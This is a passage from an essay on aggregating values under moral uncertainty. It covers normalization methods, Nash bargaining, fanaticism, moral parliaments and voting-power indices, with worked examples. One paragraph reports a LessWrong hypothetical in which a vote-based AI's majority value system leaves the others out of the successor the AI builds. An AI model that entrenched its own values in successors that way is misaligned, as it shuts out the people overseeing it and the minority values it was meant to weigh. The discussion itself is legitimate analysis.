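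The ownership fallback in Procreation passes Diffractor's test, because each theory's favourite programme is its best use of its share whatever the other does. Letting the theories choose their fallbacks strategically could change the results greatly. Suppose a donor splits 100 units 60/40 between causes A and B, and component B could use its 40 units to undo 80 units of work on cause A. If B threatened to do so, the fallback would be −20 for A and 0 for B. The unweighted Nash product would then give A 40 units and B 60, reversing the split without any change in the credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues rule out such threats by stipulating that, without a deal, each theory spends its share as it actually recommends.

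## Putting values on one scale: range and variance normalization

Unlike the Nash rule, the weighted sum needs no fallback, because adding a constant to one component's utilities raises every option's total by the same amount. But it adds the components' utilities together, so they have to be on a common scale, which the Nash rule doesn't require. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, so the theorem doesn't supply that scale.

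*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) illustrates the problem using two theories, one measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes, so an agent with 99% credence in the first theory would still nearly always follow the second.

*Normalization* puts utilities on a common scale by dividing each component's numbers by some measure of how spread out they are. If the spreads are s_A and s_B, the weighted total becomes

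(w / s_A) × u_A + ((1 − w) / s_B) × u_B

A component's *effective weight* is therefore its credence divided by the spread of its utilities, whereas under the Nash rule the divisor was the component's current gain. Doubling component A's spread halves its effective weight. If credence is split 50/50 between two components, this has the same effect as cutting A's credence to 33%. A change of scale can therefore shift bargaining power even when the agent's credences stay the same.

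MacAskill and colleagues show that the value of saving a person can't serve as a common unit for utilitarianism and prioritarianism, even though both theories agree that saving two similar people is twice as choiceworthy as saving one. The exchange rate between the theories depends on whose life is used to set it. Suppose a drug gives Annie nine more years, and the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its length. If Annie is 16, the drug is worth 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If she is 64, the drug is still worth 9 on utilitarianism but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals about 17 utilitarian ones.

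They also discuss Brian Hedden's example of a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it. If a unit of total wellbeing counts the same as a unit of average wellbeing, the weighted sum favours the policy unless credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion. If the two scales are instead set to agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost every practical decision, even for someone who thinks it is much less likely to be right than total utilitarianism.

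### Fanaticism under a weighted sum

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), Szabo, Such and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. The right room contains a collapsed person who will otherwise die. The left room has a 50% chance of containing four people. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores the left room −1 and the right room −2, and 1% credence in a deontological theory that scores the left room −10,000 and the right room −1,000. The credence-weighted totals are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right. It would go right at any credence in the deontological theory above about 0.011%.

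Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k-fanatical* if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, one can add theories with a total credence of at most k that dictate the ranking of the options. They prove that the weighted sum is k-fanatical for every k above zero, because an added theory can dictate the ranking if it assigns large enough differences in value between the options.

They propose two alternatives. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest scores for each option, up to a set share of credence at each end, and averages the rest. With a 10% trim, the robot ignores the deontological theory and goes left. A weighted median uses the score in the middle of the credence distribution. It is never fanatical, but once one theory has more than half the credence, the other theories have no effect.

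Neither alternative makes the robot's choice less abrupt, but both move the switch to a less alarming credence than 0.011%. With the 10% trim, the robot switches rooms if its credence in the deontological theory rises from 10% to 11%. With the median, it switches at 50%.

### Four measures of spread

Normalization attacks fanaticism differently, by preventing a theory from gaining influence just by using bigger numbers. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, compare several methods, each of which equalises a different measure of spread:

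- *Range normalization* equalises the difference between a theory's best and worst options.
- *Variance normalization* equalises the average squared distance from the theory's mean score. In practice, this means dividing by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.
- *Mean-absolute-difference normalization* equalises the average gap between two randomly chosen options.
- *Median-deviation normalization* equalises the average distance between an option and the median option.

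The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000. The relative utilitarian bargaining solution uses the same rescaling if the fallback is each component's worst option. Others had suggested equalising the gap between the mean and the best option, or between the mean and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both because they would give different amounts of influence to a theory with a few terrible options and to the same theory with all its values negated.

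The choice among the four measures can matter a lot. Suppose there are 100 options. An absolutist theory scores the 50 it forbids at −1 and the 50 it permits at +1. A utilitarian theory scores 49 options at −1, 49 at +1, one catastrophe at −100 and one triumph at +100. The agent faces an everyday choice between two options, one scoring +1 on the absolutist theory and −1 on the utilitarian theory, and the other the reverse. The last column shows how much credence the absolutist theory needs to prevail.

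| Measure of spread | Absolutist theory | Utilitarian theory | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 14.2 | 7% |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 4.9 | 17% |
| Median deviation | 1 | 3.0 | 25% |

If the agent took the original numbers to be on a common scale already, the absolutist theory would need 50%.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against range normalization with a more extreme version of this contrast. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory and 99% in a utilitarian theory whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Under range normalization, Sophie therefore shouldn't lie, even if her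 credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%. If she has four relatives to save and the utilitarian scale spans 20 billion lives, the break-even credence in the absolutist theory is about one in five billion.

This is a strong objection to range normalization, which is supposed to prevent this kind of takeover. But variance normalization helps only if the extreme options are rare enough. If the catastrophe and the triumph in the table were 100 times as extreme, the absolutist theory would need only 0.07% credence under variance normalization.

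### Equal say as distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge the methods by the principle of *equal say*, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over the agent's decisions. They make this principle precise in two ways.

The first starts from a theory that gives every option the same score. Such a theory has no influence on the agent's choice, so we can measure any other theory's influence by how far its scores are from being equal. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with its score for option A on one axis and its score for option B on the other. Theories that score both options equally lie on the diagonal. A theory that scores A at 4 and B at 1 is three times as far from the diagonal as one that scores them 3 and 4. Giving the theories equal influence means scaling their scores until they are equally far from the diagonal.

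With more options the graph has more dimensions, but the method is the same. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the original theory's mean score, and the straight-line distance to it is proportional to the standard deviation of the original theory's scores. Giving theories equal say therefore requires variance normalization.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other normalization methods. If distance is the sum of the differences in the options' scores, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the median score, which leads to median-deviation normalization. If distance is the largest single difference, the nearest indifferent theory gives every option the score halfway between the best and worst, which leads to range normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this is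 partly a matter of mathematical taste. So this argument can't rule out range normalization, and the case against range normalization still rests on examples like Sophie's.

### Equal say as voting power

In the second approach, we consider what happens when a theory gains a tiny amount of credence, assuming we don't yet know how the rest of the agent's credence is divided.

Let S(A) and S(B) be the existing weighted totals for two options. Giving a theory T an extra credence of p changes the gap between them from S(A) − S(B) to

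(1 − p)(S(A) − S(B)) + p(T(A) − T(B))

Suppose we add a small weight p to theory T, which favours option A over option B. This reverses the ranking only if B was ahead by less than about p × (T(A) − T(B)). When p is small, the chance that B's lead was that narrow is proportional to T(A) − T(B). Averaged over pairs of options, a theory's chance of changing the decision is therefore proportional to the mean absolute difference between the values it assigns to two options. Mean-absolute-difference normalization scales the theories so that this chance is equal for all of them.

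But some decisions also matter more than others under a given theory. Under utilitarianism, preventing a million deaths matters much more than preventing a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore multiply each chance of changing the decision by the theory's gain from the change, which is again T(A) − T(B). This squares the gap, and the average squared gap between two options is twice the variance. They prove that variance normalization is the only method that equalises this expected gain across theories, provided that the agent uses the same scale to make decisions and to measure the gains.

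Both results assume that, before we know the credences, every option is equally likely to turn out best and no set of scores is ruled out. They also assume that the chance an option is available doesn't depend on which other options are available, and they require technical conditions on smoothness and boundedness. The assumption about availability is the least realistic, since a donor who can give 60 units to a cause can nearly always give 59.

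Variance normalization is the only method that both approaches can support, which is the main reason Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour it. The second approach also comes close to measuring how a component responds to its weight, but only as an average over many possible decisions. A small gain in credence leaves most of those decisions unchanged and completely reverses a few.

### Abdullah's fourth grant

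The case of the grant-maker Abdullah shows how unstable a normalized scale can be. He is split 50/50 between an all-species view and a humans-only view. These views respectively give cash transfers 10 and 10, vegan leaflets 20 and 0, and the disease project 15 and 9. The fourth application, the hopeless rat experiments, scores −50 and 0. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that adding such an option can change the verdict when the scale depends on the available options. The table gives the weighted totals, with the winner in bold.

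| Grant | Range, three grants | Range, four grants | Variance, three grants | Variance, four grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 1.00 | **0.57** | 2.34 | **1.23** |
| Vegan leaflets | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.45 | 0.35 |
| Disease project | **1.20** | 0.56 | **2.84** | 1.21 |
| Rat experiments | – | −0.36 | – | −0.88 |

The rat experiments widen the all-species view's range from 10 to 70 but leave the humans-only view's range at 10, so the all-species view's effective weight falls to a seventh of what it was. If only three grants were available, Abdullah would have to lower his credence in that view from 50% to 12.5% to get the same effect. The Nash rule also switched to cash transfers when its fallback was each theory's worst available outcome.

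*Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Kenneth Arrow complained in 1951 that scaling everyone's utilities from 0 to 1 over all the options makes the result depend on options nobody would choose. He called the method "extremely unsatisfactory."

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring spread only among options on the Pareto frontier. The rat experiments are not on the frontier, so the ranges return to 10 and 10 and the disease project wins again. Gonczarowski and Segev provide some independent support for the range version of this proposal. They prove that only one measure of how far an outcome falls short of the social optimum satisfies their six axioms, up to the choice of unit. This measure adds up everyone's utilities after dividing each person's by its range over the Pareto frontier. Their axioms treat all individuals alike, but we could represent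 60/40 credences by three copies of one theory and two of the other, as in Kalai's argument for the weighted Nash solution.

The repair works only for dominated options. If the vegan leaflets, which are on the frontier, are removed, the two views' ranges become 5 and 1, and cash transfers tie with the disease project when credence is split 50/50. At 49% credence in the all-species view, cash transfers win, although the disease project would have won with the leaflets still available.

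### Narrow and broad scales

All the calculations for Abdullah used *narrow* normalization, which sets the scale for each decision using only that decision's options. *Broad* normalization sets one scale for all the decisions the agent might face.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every narrow method that equalises a measure of spread can produce cycles. Take three options and three theories:

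| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow method gives each theory's favourite a score of 1 and the other option 0, regardless of how strongly the theory prefers it. The option with more credence behind it therefore wins. B beats A by 70% to 30%, C beats B by 70% to 30%, and A beats C by 60% to 40%, so the agent's choices form a cycle. Changing the credences doesn't remove the cycle as long as each of the three theories has less than half. If the agent instead kept the scores in the table for every decision, the totals would be 1.1 for C, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for A, so C would beat B and B would beat A.

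Narrow methods also can't represent a decision as more important under one theory than under another. Whether to tell a small lie may matter greatly under a Kantian theory and hardly at all under utilitarianism, but a narrow method gives both theories the same spread. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer the broad version.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version, even though two of them also wrote the paper with Cotton-Barratt. One of their two main reasons is that Abdullah could use a broad method only if he knew roughly where his grants fall among all possible options, and it's hard to see how he could know that. The paper with Cotton-Barratt answers this objection by explaining that its account describes which choice is correct and isn't meant as a procedure for making decisions.

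The book also plays down the problem of letting unchosen options affect the result. The usual worries are that someone could exploit an agent with cyclical preferences, or that voters could misrepresent their rankings. MacAskill and colleagues doubt that the first worry is sound, and they point out that moral theories can't misrepresent anything. But these replies don't address stability. An agent that uses a narrow method redistributes power among its values whenever its list of options changes, and few agents control that list.

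### Normalization moves the flip

Whichever method Abdullah uses, he adds up weighted utilities, so his choice still jumps when his credences cross a break-even point. The table shows where the jumps occur as his credence in the all-species view rises.

| Scale | Cash transfers win below | Vegan leaflets win above |
|---|---|---|
| Range, three grants | 17% | 64% |
| Variance, three grants | 15% | 62% |
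| Range, four grants | 58% | 93% |
| Variance, four grants | 54% | 91% |

The disease project wins between the two break-even points. The fourth application moves the upper break-even point by nearly 30 percentage points, but the whole grant still switches to the leaflets at that point. Changing from range to variance normalization moves the break-even points by only a few percentage points.

Options with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line on the graph of payoffs. Normalization changes the slope of that line but doesn't bend it. The Nash rule avoids jumps along the frontier because a component's effective weight rises as its gain shrinks. Under a normalized sum, the effective weights stay fixed while the agent compares its options, so the choice can move all the way to an extreme.

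In Torn Up, the donor Jane's break-even credence in the deworming theory rose from 50% to about 69% when the value the soup-kitchen theory assigned to soup kitchens doubled. With any of the four narrow methods, it is 50% in both cases, so the size of the number each theory assigns to its top-ranked charity no longer affects her choice. But she still switches from giving everything to soup kitchens at 49% credence to giving everything to deworming at 51%.

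### Which options to count

Measures of spread other than the range depend on how we count options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options, which score 18, 16, 6 and 0 on one theory and 10, 4, 4 and 22 on another. Both theories have a variance of 54. Suppose we split the last option into two morally equivalent versions, such as flicking a switch to the left or to the right. The variances become 59.2 and 66.2, so variance normalization gives the second theory less weight relative to the first. An agent with 39% credence in the first theory would choose the last option before the split and the first option after it.

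This resembles the problem that My Favourite Theory had with counting theories. MacAskill and colleagues answer it by giving each option a size, or *measure*, with the sizes adding up to 1. When an option splits in two, its size splits too, so the variance stays the same. Range normalization can't handle theories that have no best or worst option, such as total utilitarianism. With a measure, variance normalization can handle many of them, as long as extreme options are rare enough.

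The agent still needs a way to decide how much weight each option gets in the normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the agent's *fundamental prior*, the probabilities it would assign to options before seeing any evidence. If it used its current probabilities instead, learning ordinary facts would change the balance of power between moral theories.

This gives a fixed answer in principle, but hardly anyone could say what their fundamental prior is, and the answer depends on its details. In the example with 100 options, the catastrophe and the triumph each had a measure of 1%, and the absolutist theory needed 7% credence to prevail under variance normalization. If each had a measure of 0.1%, the theory would need 18%. So an agent with precise credences could still be very unsure of its effective weights.

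### Theories with higher stakes

A more basic objection is that some theories may claim that more is at stake than others do. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that also counts animals, each at half the value of a human. A world with 100 humans and 800 animals is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. The natural reading is that the theories agree about the humans and disagree only about the animals. But if that world and an empty one are the best and worst options, range normalization gives the full world the same score on both theories, so each human counts for only a fifth as much on the second theory as on the first.

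Their other example is Meursault, who gradually becomes a nihilist. He first stops believing that art has value, then that other people's interests matter, and finally that his own happiness does. It seems natural to say that less and less is at stake on his view. But normalization keeps the spread constant, so whatever he still values becomes more important at each step. When he gives up the last value, his theory ranks all options equally and suddenly has no influence. Its spread is then zero, and normalization leaves it unchanged because we can't divide by zero. A normalized sum can therefore jump in response to a tiny change in what a theory values, as well as to a tiny change in credence.

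One might also doubt that equal say for theories is a sensible goal. We owe fairness to people, and it's hard to see how anyone could be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake, we should presumably represent it that way.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply by distinguishing three uses of normalization. It could describe how theories really compare, override that comparison to keep high-stakes theories from dominating, or provide a scale where no real comparison exists. They think equal say is relevant to the last two uses but disagree among themselves about the first. MacAskill and colleagues use variance normalization only for the third. If there's no fact about how two theories compare, neither can really have higher stakes than the other, and equal say is at least a principled way to choose a scale.

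That seems the most defensible position, but it limits where normalization applies. Abdullah's two views are both forms of utilitarianism that differ only over which creatures count, so on this account he shouldn't normalize them. He could instead use the value they both place on human lives as the common unit. If the original scores already use that unit, the disease project wins at 50/50 whether or not anyone applies to experiment on rats.

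## Votes in a moral parliament: seats and power

Normalization tries to give theories with equal credence an equal say by rescaling their scores. A moral parliament gives them equal numbers of delegates instead, and nobody has to compare the scores. According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom outlined it in a blog post on 1 January 2009, and the first formal account followed in 2021. The procedure has three steps:

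1. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, a theory with 40% credence gets 40 delegates.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise.
3. The delegates vote, and the agent does what they decide.

Bostrom gives the example of someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give up influence on most issues in exchange for getting their way on the few they consider most important. The person might then donate some income to reducing existential risks and otherwise live selfishly. But this depends on the voting rule, because if a simple majority decides every motion, the egoist delegates can win alone with 90% of the seats and have no reason to concede anything.

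### Seats and power under majority rule

In *Voting Power*, Napel (2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. Any two of them form a majority and none can win alone, so all three have the same power. Two standard indices measure this kind of power.

In the *Shapley–Shubik index*, voters join a coalition one at a time, and the voter whose votes first give it a majority is *pivotal*. A voter's index is the share of all possible orderings in which that voter is pivotal.

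The *Banzhaf index* ignores the order in which voters join a coalition. For each voter, we count the combinations of other voters that would lose without this voter but win with their vote. Dividing each voter's count by the sum of all the counts gives shares that add up to 1.

*Voting power*, a blog post about the US Electoral College, applies both indices to three states with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where 51 are needed to win. Any two states have enough votes to win, so the second state to join is always pivotal, and each state is second in two of the six orderings. Each state can also turn two losing combinations into winning ones, so both indices give each state a third of the power. The table shows what happens to three moral theories when seats move between them.

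| Seats for A, B, C | Shapley–Shubik power (%) | Banzhaf power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 34, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 49, 49, 2 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 50, 48, 2 | 67, 17, 17 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 51, 47, 2 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0 |

When theories A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 seats, C has as much power as it would with 33. Moving one seat from B to A doubles A's Shapley–Shubik power, and moving a second makes A a dictator, leaving B with 47 seats and no power. *Voting power* explains that Luxembourg also had no power in the original European Economic Community. A motion needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result.

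These indices average over all combinations or orderings as if they were equally likely, but moral theories don't combine at random. Suppose A, B and C hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. If B and C are versions of utilitarianism that agree on most questions, they control 51 seats together, and A's delegates lose nearly every vote. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) makes the same point about legislatures, where a faction with 49% of the seats may be unable to influence any decision.

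A majority could also make its advantage permanent. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant describes an AI that chooses by a vote among several value systems and is about to build its successor. A majority could vote to leave the other value systems out of the successor. The participant reports that people at two workshops looked for a voting system that reliably prevents this and didn't find one.

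### Proportional chances voting

To avoid majority dictatorship, Newberry and Ord suggest *proportional chances voting*. Each delegate casts one vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If every delegate votes for their theory's favourite option, this is the same as the random dictator lottery. Moving one percentage point of credence from one theory to another then moves one percentage point of probability from the first theory's favourite option to the second's.

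The rule also gives delegates a reason to compromise. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to components A and B, and A has 60 delegates while B has 40. If all the delegates vote for their favourites, A's expected payoff is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, but if they all vote for the compromise, each component gets 0.7. Under majority rule, A's delegates would reject the compromise because they could get 1 for certain.

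Even a small minority has something to offer. At 80/20, A's delegates expect 0.8, so they won't agree to a guaranteed compromise worth 0.7. But suppose B's 20 delegates agree to vote for the compromise if 28 of A's delegates do too. The compromise then has a 48% chance of winning, and A's favourite has 52%. Both sides gain, since A's expected payoff rises from 0.8 to about 0.86 and B's rises from 0.2 to about 0.34.

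These deals have to be binding. A delegate for A who breaks the agreement moves one percentage point of probability from an option worth 0.7 to one worth 1, whatever the others do. The same is true for B's delegates, so without enforcement all the delegates would go back to voting for their favourites.

Heitzig and Simmons build the enforcement into the ballot with a method called *MaxParC*, in which each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means "I approve of this option if fewer than 13% of voters don't." The method works out who approves of what, then draws one voter's ballot at random and picks the most widely approved option among those that voter approves. If everyone rates a compromise above zero, it is certain to win. If not, voters who made their approval conditional on wide support keep their share of the lottery.

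In over 2.5 million simulated group decisions, average satisfaction was about 67% under plurality voting, 61% under MaxParC and 57% when a random ballot decided, on a scale where each voter's least-preferred option counts as 0% and their favourite as 100%. So protecting minorities lowered average satisfaction, but the chance to compromise recovered some of the loss.

### Bargaining over a lottery that never happens

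A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate rejects. Newberry and Ord avoid this with a device from Bostrom's post. The delegates negotiate and vote as if a proportional lottery will decide, but the agent then takes whichever option has the most votes. Real politicians would eventually notice the deception, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

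The device works well when there is a good compromise. Lloyd describes an agent with 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. Option A scores 10 and −10 on the two theories, option B scores 9 and 9, and option C scores −10 and 10. My Favourite Theory picks A. Delegates who expect a lottery between A and C have expected scores of only 0.2 and −0.2, so they all gain by agreeing on B, and they would still agree on it if the credences were reversed.

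Now suppose the only options are to give an indivisible grant to cause A or to cause B. Any change in the odds helps one side at the other's expense, so the delegates have no deal to make. If credence is split 51/49, they vote 51 to 49 and cause A gets the whole grant, while at 49/51 cause B gets it. The delegates expected a two-point shift in credence to change each cause's chance of winning by two points, but it moves the whole grant from A to B, just as it does under My Favourite Theory.

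A participant in the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* raises a worse version of this case. The slightly more probable theory rates option A a little better than B, while the other theory rates A vastly worse. If this is the only decision, the parliament picks A. Others suggest giving the losing side something to trade, either by having the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up or by adding dummy bills that never take effect.

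When the compromise is only fairly good, the device can cancel a minority's gains. In the 80/20 deal above, B's delegates raised their expected payoff from 0.2 to 0.34. But A's favourite has 52 votes to the compromise's 48, so the agent takes A's favourite and B gets nothing.

The credence at which the agent switches from the compromise to A's favourite depends on how the delegates share the gains from a deal. Under the unweighted Nash rule, the agent switches when A has 79% of the seats. If A's delegates can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it switches at 65%, and if B's delegates can, at 85%. As Kaczmarek and colleagues point out, Newberry and Ord don't say which model of bargaining applies, so an agent with 75% credence in A can't work out what to do from their proposal.

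The delegates' belief in the lottery can also split the vote. Suppose eight theories with 11% credence each favour slightly different versions of a plan, and option X is terrible according to all eight. A ninth theory, with 12% credence, favours X. Delegates who believe in the lottery have no reason to unite behind one version, because X's chance would be 12% either way. X therefore wins by 12 votes to 11, although 88 delegates think it terrible. Newberry and Ord say that the parliament doesn't depend on how we count theories, since delegates vote as individuals, but that holds only when similar theories favour the same option. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests approval voting, in which delegates can vote for as many options as they like. That would solve this case, but the parliament would no longer be the one Newberry and Ord describe.

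Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a similar device as one version of their theory and consider the worry that it is ad hoc. They reply that a theory of moral uncertainty should recommend a concrete plan of action, which a lottery doesn't do. That's a good reason to want a definite answer, but it doesn't explain why delegates should bargain under a false belief about how their votes will count.

### Kira's Dinner

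Newberry and Ord illustrate their proposal with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Her credence is divided between four views:

- Human Welfare (40%) counts only human welfare, so it permits only the pie.
- Vertebrate Welfare (30%) also counts pigs but not clams, so it permits only the linguine.
- Animal Welfare (10%) counts clams too, so it permits only the curry.
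- No Pork (20%) forbids pork and permits both other dishes.

My Favourite Theory picks the pie. *My Favourite Option*, which picks whatever is most likely to be permissible, chooses the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think that MEC would probably choose the curry, because much more seems to be at stake for the animals than for Kira's enjoyment. They expect the parliament to choose the curry too, because delegates for three of the views would bargain against the pie, Animal Welfare's delegates would bargain against the linguine, and nobody would object strongly to the curry.

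If dinner is the only decision, these delegates seem to have little to offer each other. The curry is the worst dish according to Human Welfare, so its 40 delegates would rather keep their 40% chance of the pie. Vertebrate Welfare's delegates prefer the linguine, and Animal Welfare's ten votes already go to the curry. Without a deal, the 20 No Pork delegates decide which dish wins, although they are indifferent between the linguine and the curry. The linguine wins with 50 votes if they support it, but if they vote for the curry, the pie wins by 40 votes to 30 and 30, which is the result they wanted to prevent. The curry becomes plausible if the delegates can also trade votes on other decisions, since Human Welfare's delegates might give up a slightly nicer dinner in return for a small concession.

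If the 60 delegates who oppose pork do unite behind the curry, Kira's credences would have to move by the amounts in the table to change each verdict.

| Rule | Verdict | A shift that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Pork pie | More than 5 points from Human Welfare to Vertebrate Welfare |
| My Favourite Option | Linguine | More than 5 points from Vertebrate Welfare to Human Welfare |
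| Parliament with a united anti-pork bloc | Lentil curry | More than 10 points from the bloc to Human Welfare |

The parliament's verdict is the most stable of the three, at least against a shift towards Human Welfare. But it also depends on Kira's 10% credence in Animal Welfare. If that credence moved to Vertebrate Welfare, the linguine would be at least as good as the curry on every remaining view and better on two of them, so the delegates would have no reason to choose the curry. Without numerical scores, we can't say how much of the 10% would have to move for them to switch.

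### Cycles

Parliaments can also make inconsistent choices. If delegates have only two options and no other decisions to make, they have nothing to trade, so the majority's choice wins. The three theories that produced a cycle under narrow normalization therefore produce the same cycle in a parliament: B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C.

Some defect of this kind is unavoidable. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which concerns voting systems that rank options without using chance. Such a system must be a dictatorship if it follows unanimous preferences and ranks any two options only by how the voters rank those two. Pairwise majority voting meets both conditions without a dictator, but only because it doesn't always produce a consistent ranking.

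Newberry and Ord call intransitivity a major theoretical defect, but also "almost a necessary price" for avoiding fanaticism. They rely on Nick Beckstead's 2013 work on empirical uncertainty, which found that every approach has at least one of three faults: it is reckless about tiny chances of enormous gains, too timid to accept small risks for such gains, or intransitive. They accept that the timid approaches may be worth exploring for moral uncertainty. Szabo and colleagues' weighted median is never fanatical, and it is transitive on a fixed scale because it gives each option a single score. However, a theory with 49% credence may have no influence on the result. An agent can therefore avoid both fanaticism and intransitivity if it is willing to ignore minority theories, but the parliament was meant to prevent them from being ignored.

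### Is a parliament a normalized sum?

Newberry and Ord note that many rules for handling moral uncertainty amount to parliaments with different procedures. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is range voting, in which delegates honestly score every option and the highest total wins. This raises the question of whether a parliament that bargains is also equivalent to a normalized sum.

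In the *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant suspects that it is. A faction has limited power, so it can push harder on one issue only by giving way on others. Normalization has a similar effect because it fixes each theory's total spread, so more spread on one choice leaves less for the rest.

Another participant tests this with an example. An agent will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. Under theory 1, A and C are the better options, and the first choice matters twice as much as the second. Under theory 2, B and D are better, and the second choice matters twice as much as the first. The theories are symmetric, so any normalization based only on the pattern of their scores must put them on the same scale. The weighted sum then picks A and D when credence in theory 1 is between one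 third and two thirds, and A and C when it is above two thirds.

The participant models the parliament as unweighted Nash bargaining, with the random dictator lottery as the fallback. At a credence of two thirds in theory 1, C and D tie on the normalized sum, but bargaining gives C only a 25% chance. At 70%, C has the higher normalized sum, but bargaining gives it only about a 33% chance. If the agent takes the option with the most votes, it switches from D to C only when its credence in theory 1 reaches about 78%.

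The participant adds that, by Harsanyi's theorem, the parliament's choice will still match some weighted sum after the fact, but the normalization may have to vary with the delegates' preferences and the agent's credences. In this example, a single scale is enough while credence in theory 1 is between about 44% and 56%, where the bargain and the equal-scale sum both pick A and D. Outside that range, the scale has to change whenever the credences do. To make the bargain one of the weighted sum's best options, we would have to shrink theory 1's scale relative to theory 2's by 14% when credence in theory 1 is 70%, and by 78% when it is 90%.

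## One decision or many: trading across issues and over time

Kira's delegates had little to offer each other when dinner was the only decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a case called "Two binary choices" to show how much difference a second decision can make. Jenny has to either kill one person or let two others die. She also has $1 million to give either to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. Her credence is split equally between a total utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory. The utilitarian theory slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours funding the extinction work. The common-sense theory slightly favours giving to the homeless and strongly opposes killing.

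| Package | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose Jenny uses the weighted Nash rule, with each theory's worst outcome as the fallback, and settles the two choices separately. Under this rule, she makes each choice by tossing a coin weighted by her credences. At 50/50, she has a one in four chance of killing the one and funding the homeless, which scores −9 on both theories. Her overall expected score is 0 on each theory. If her credence in the utilitarian theory rises to 60%, her expected score becomes 2 on that theory and −2 on the other.

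If she settles the choices together, the rule picks the package worth (9, 9). Measured from a fallback of (−10, −10), this package gains 19 on each theory, while the package that scores highest on one theory gains nothing on the other theory. From (9, 9), killing the one as well would add 1 to the utilitarian score and take 19 off the common-sense score. The rule moves in that direction only if the utilitarian theory has more than 19 times the weight of the common-sense theory. So the rule picks (9, 9) at any credence from 5% to 95%, and the ten-point shift that moved each expected score by 2 now has no effect.

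The range depends on the fallback. If the fallback is the random dictator lottery over whole packages, (9, 9) wins only from about 20% to 80%. That is still a wide range, and at 50/50 Jenny no longer risks an outcome that is terrible under both theories.

### Giving way where it matters less

The package wins because each theory concedes the choice where it has less at stake. The utilitarian theory loses 1 point on the killing and gains 19 on the money, and the common-sense theory makes the same trade with the two choices swapped.

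More generally, suppose two components disagree about two issues. Component A has S at stake on the first issue and a smaller amount, s, on the second, while component B has the reverse. If each gets its way on the issue that matters more to it, both gain S over their worst outcomes. Giving A the second issue as well would add s to A's payoff and subtract S from B's. This split therefore wins as long as neither component's weight is above S/(S + s).

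| Stakes on the two issues | Weights at which the package wins |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% only |
| 2 to 1 | 33% to 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% to 80% |
| 19 to 1 | 5% to 95% |

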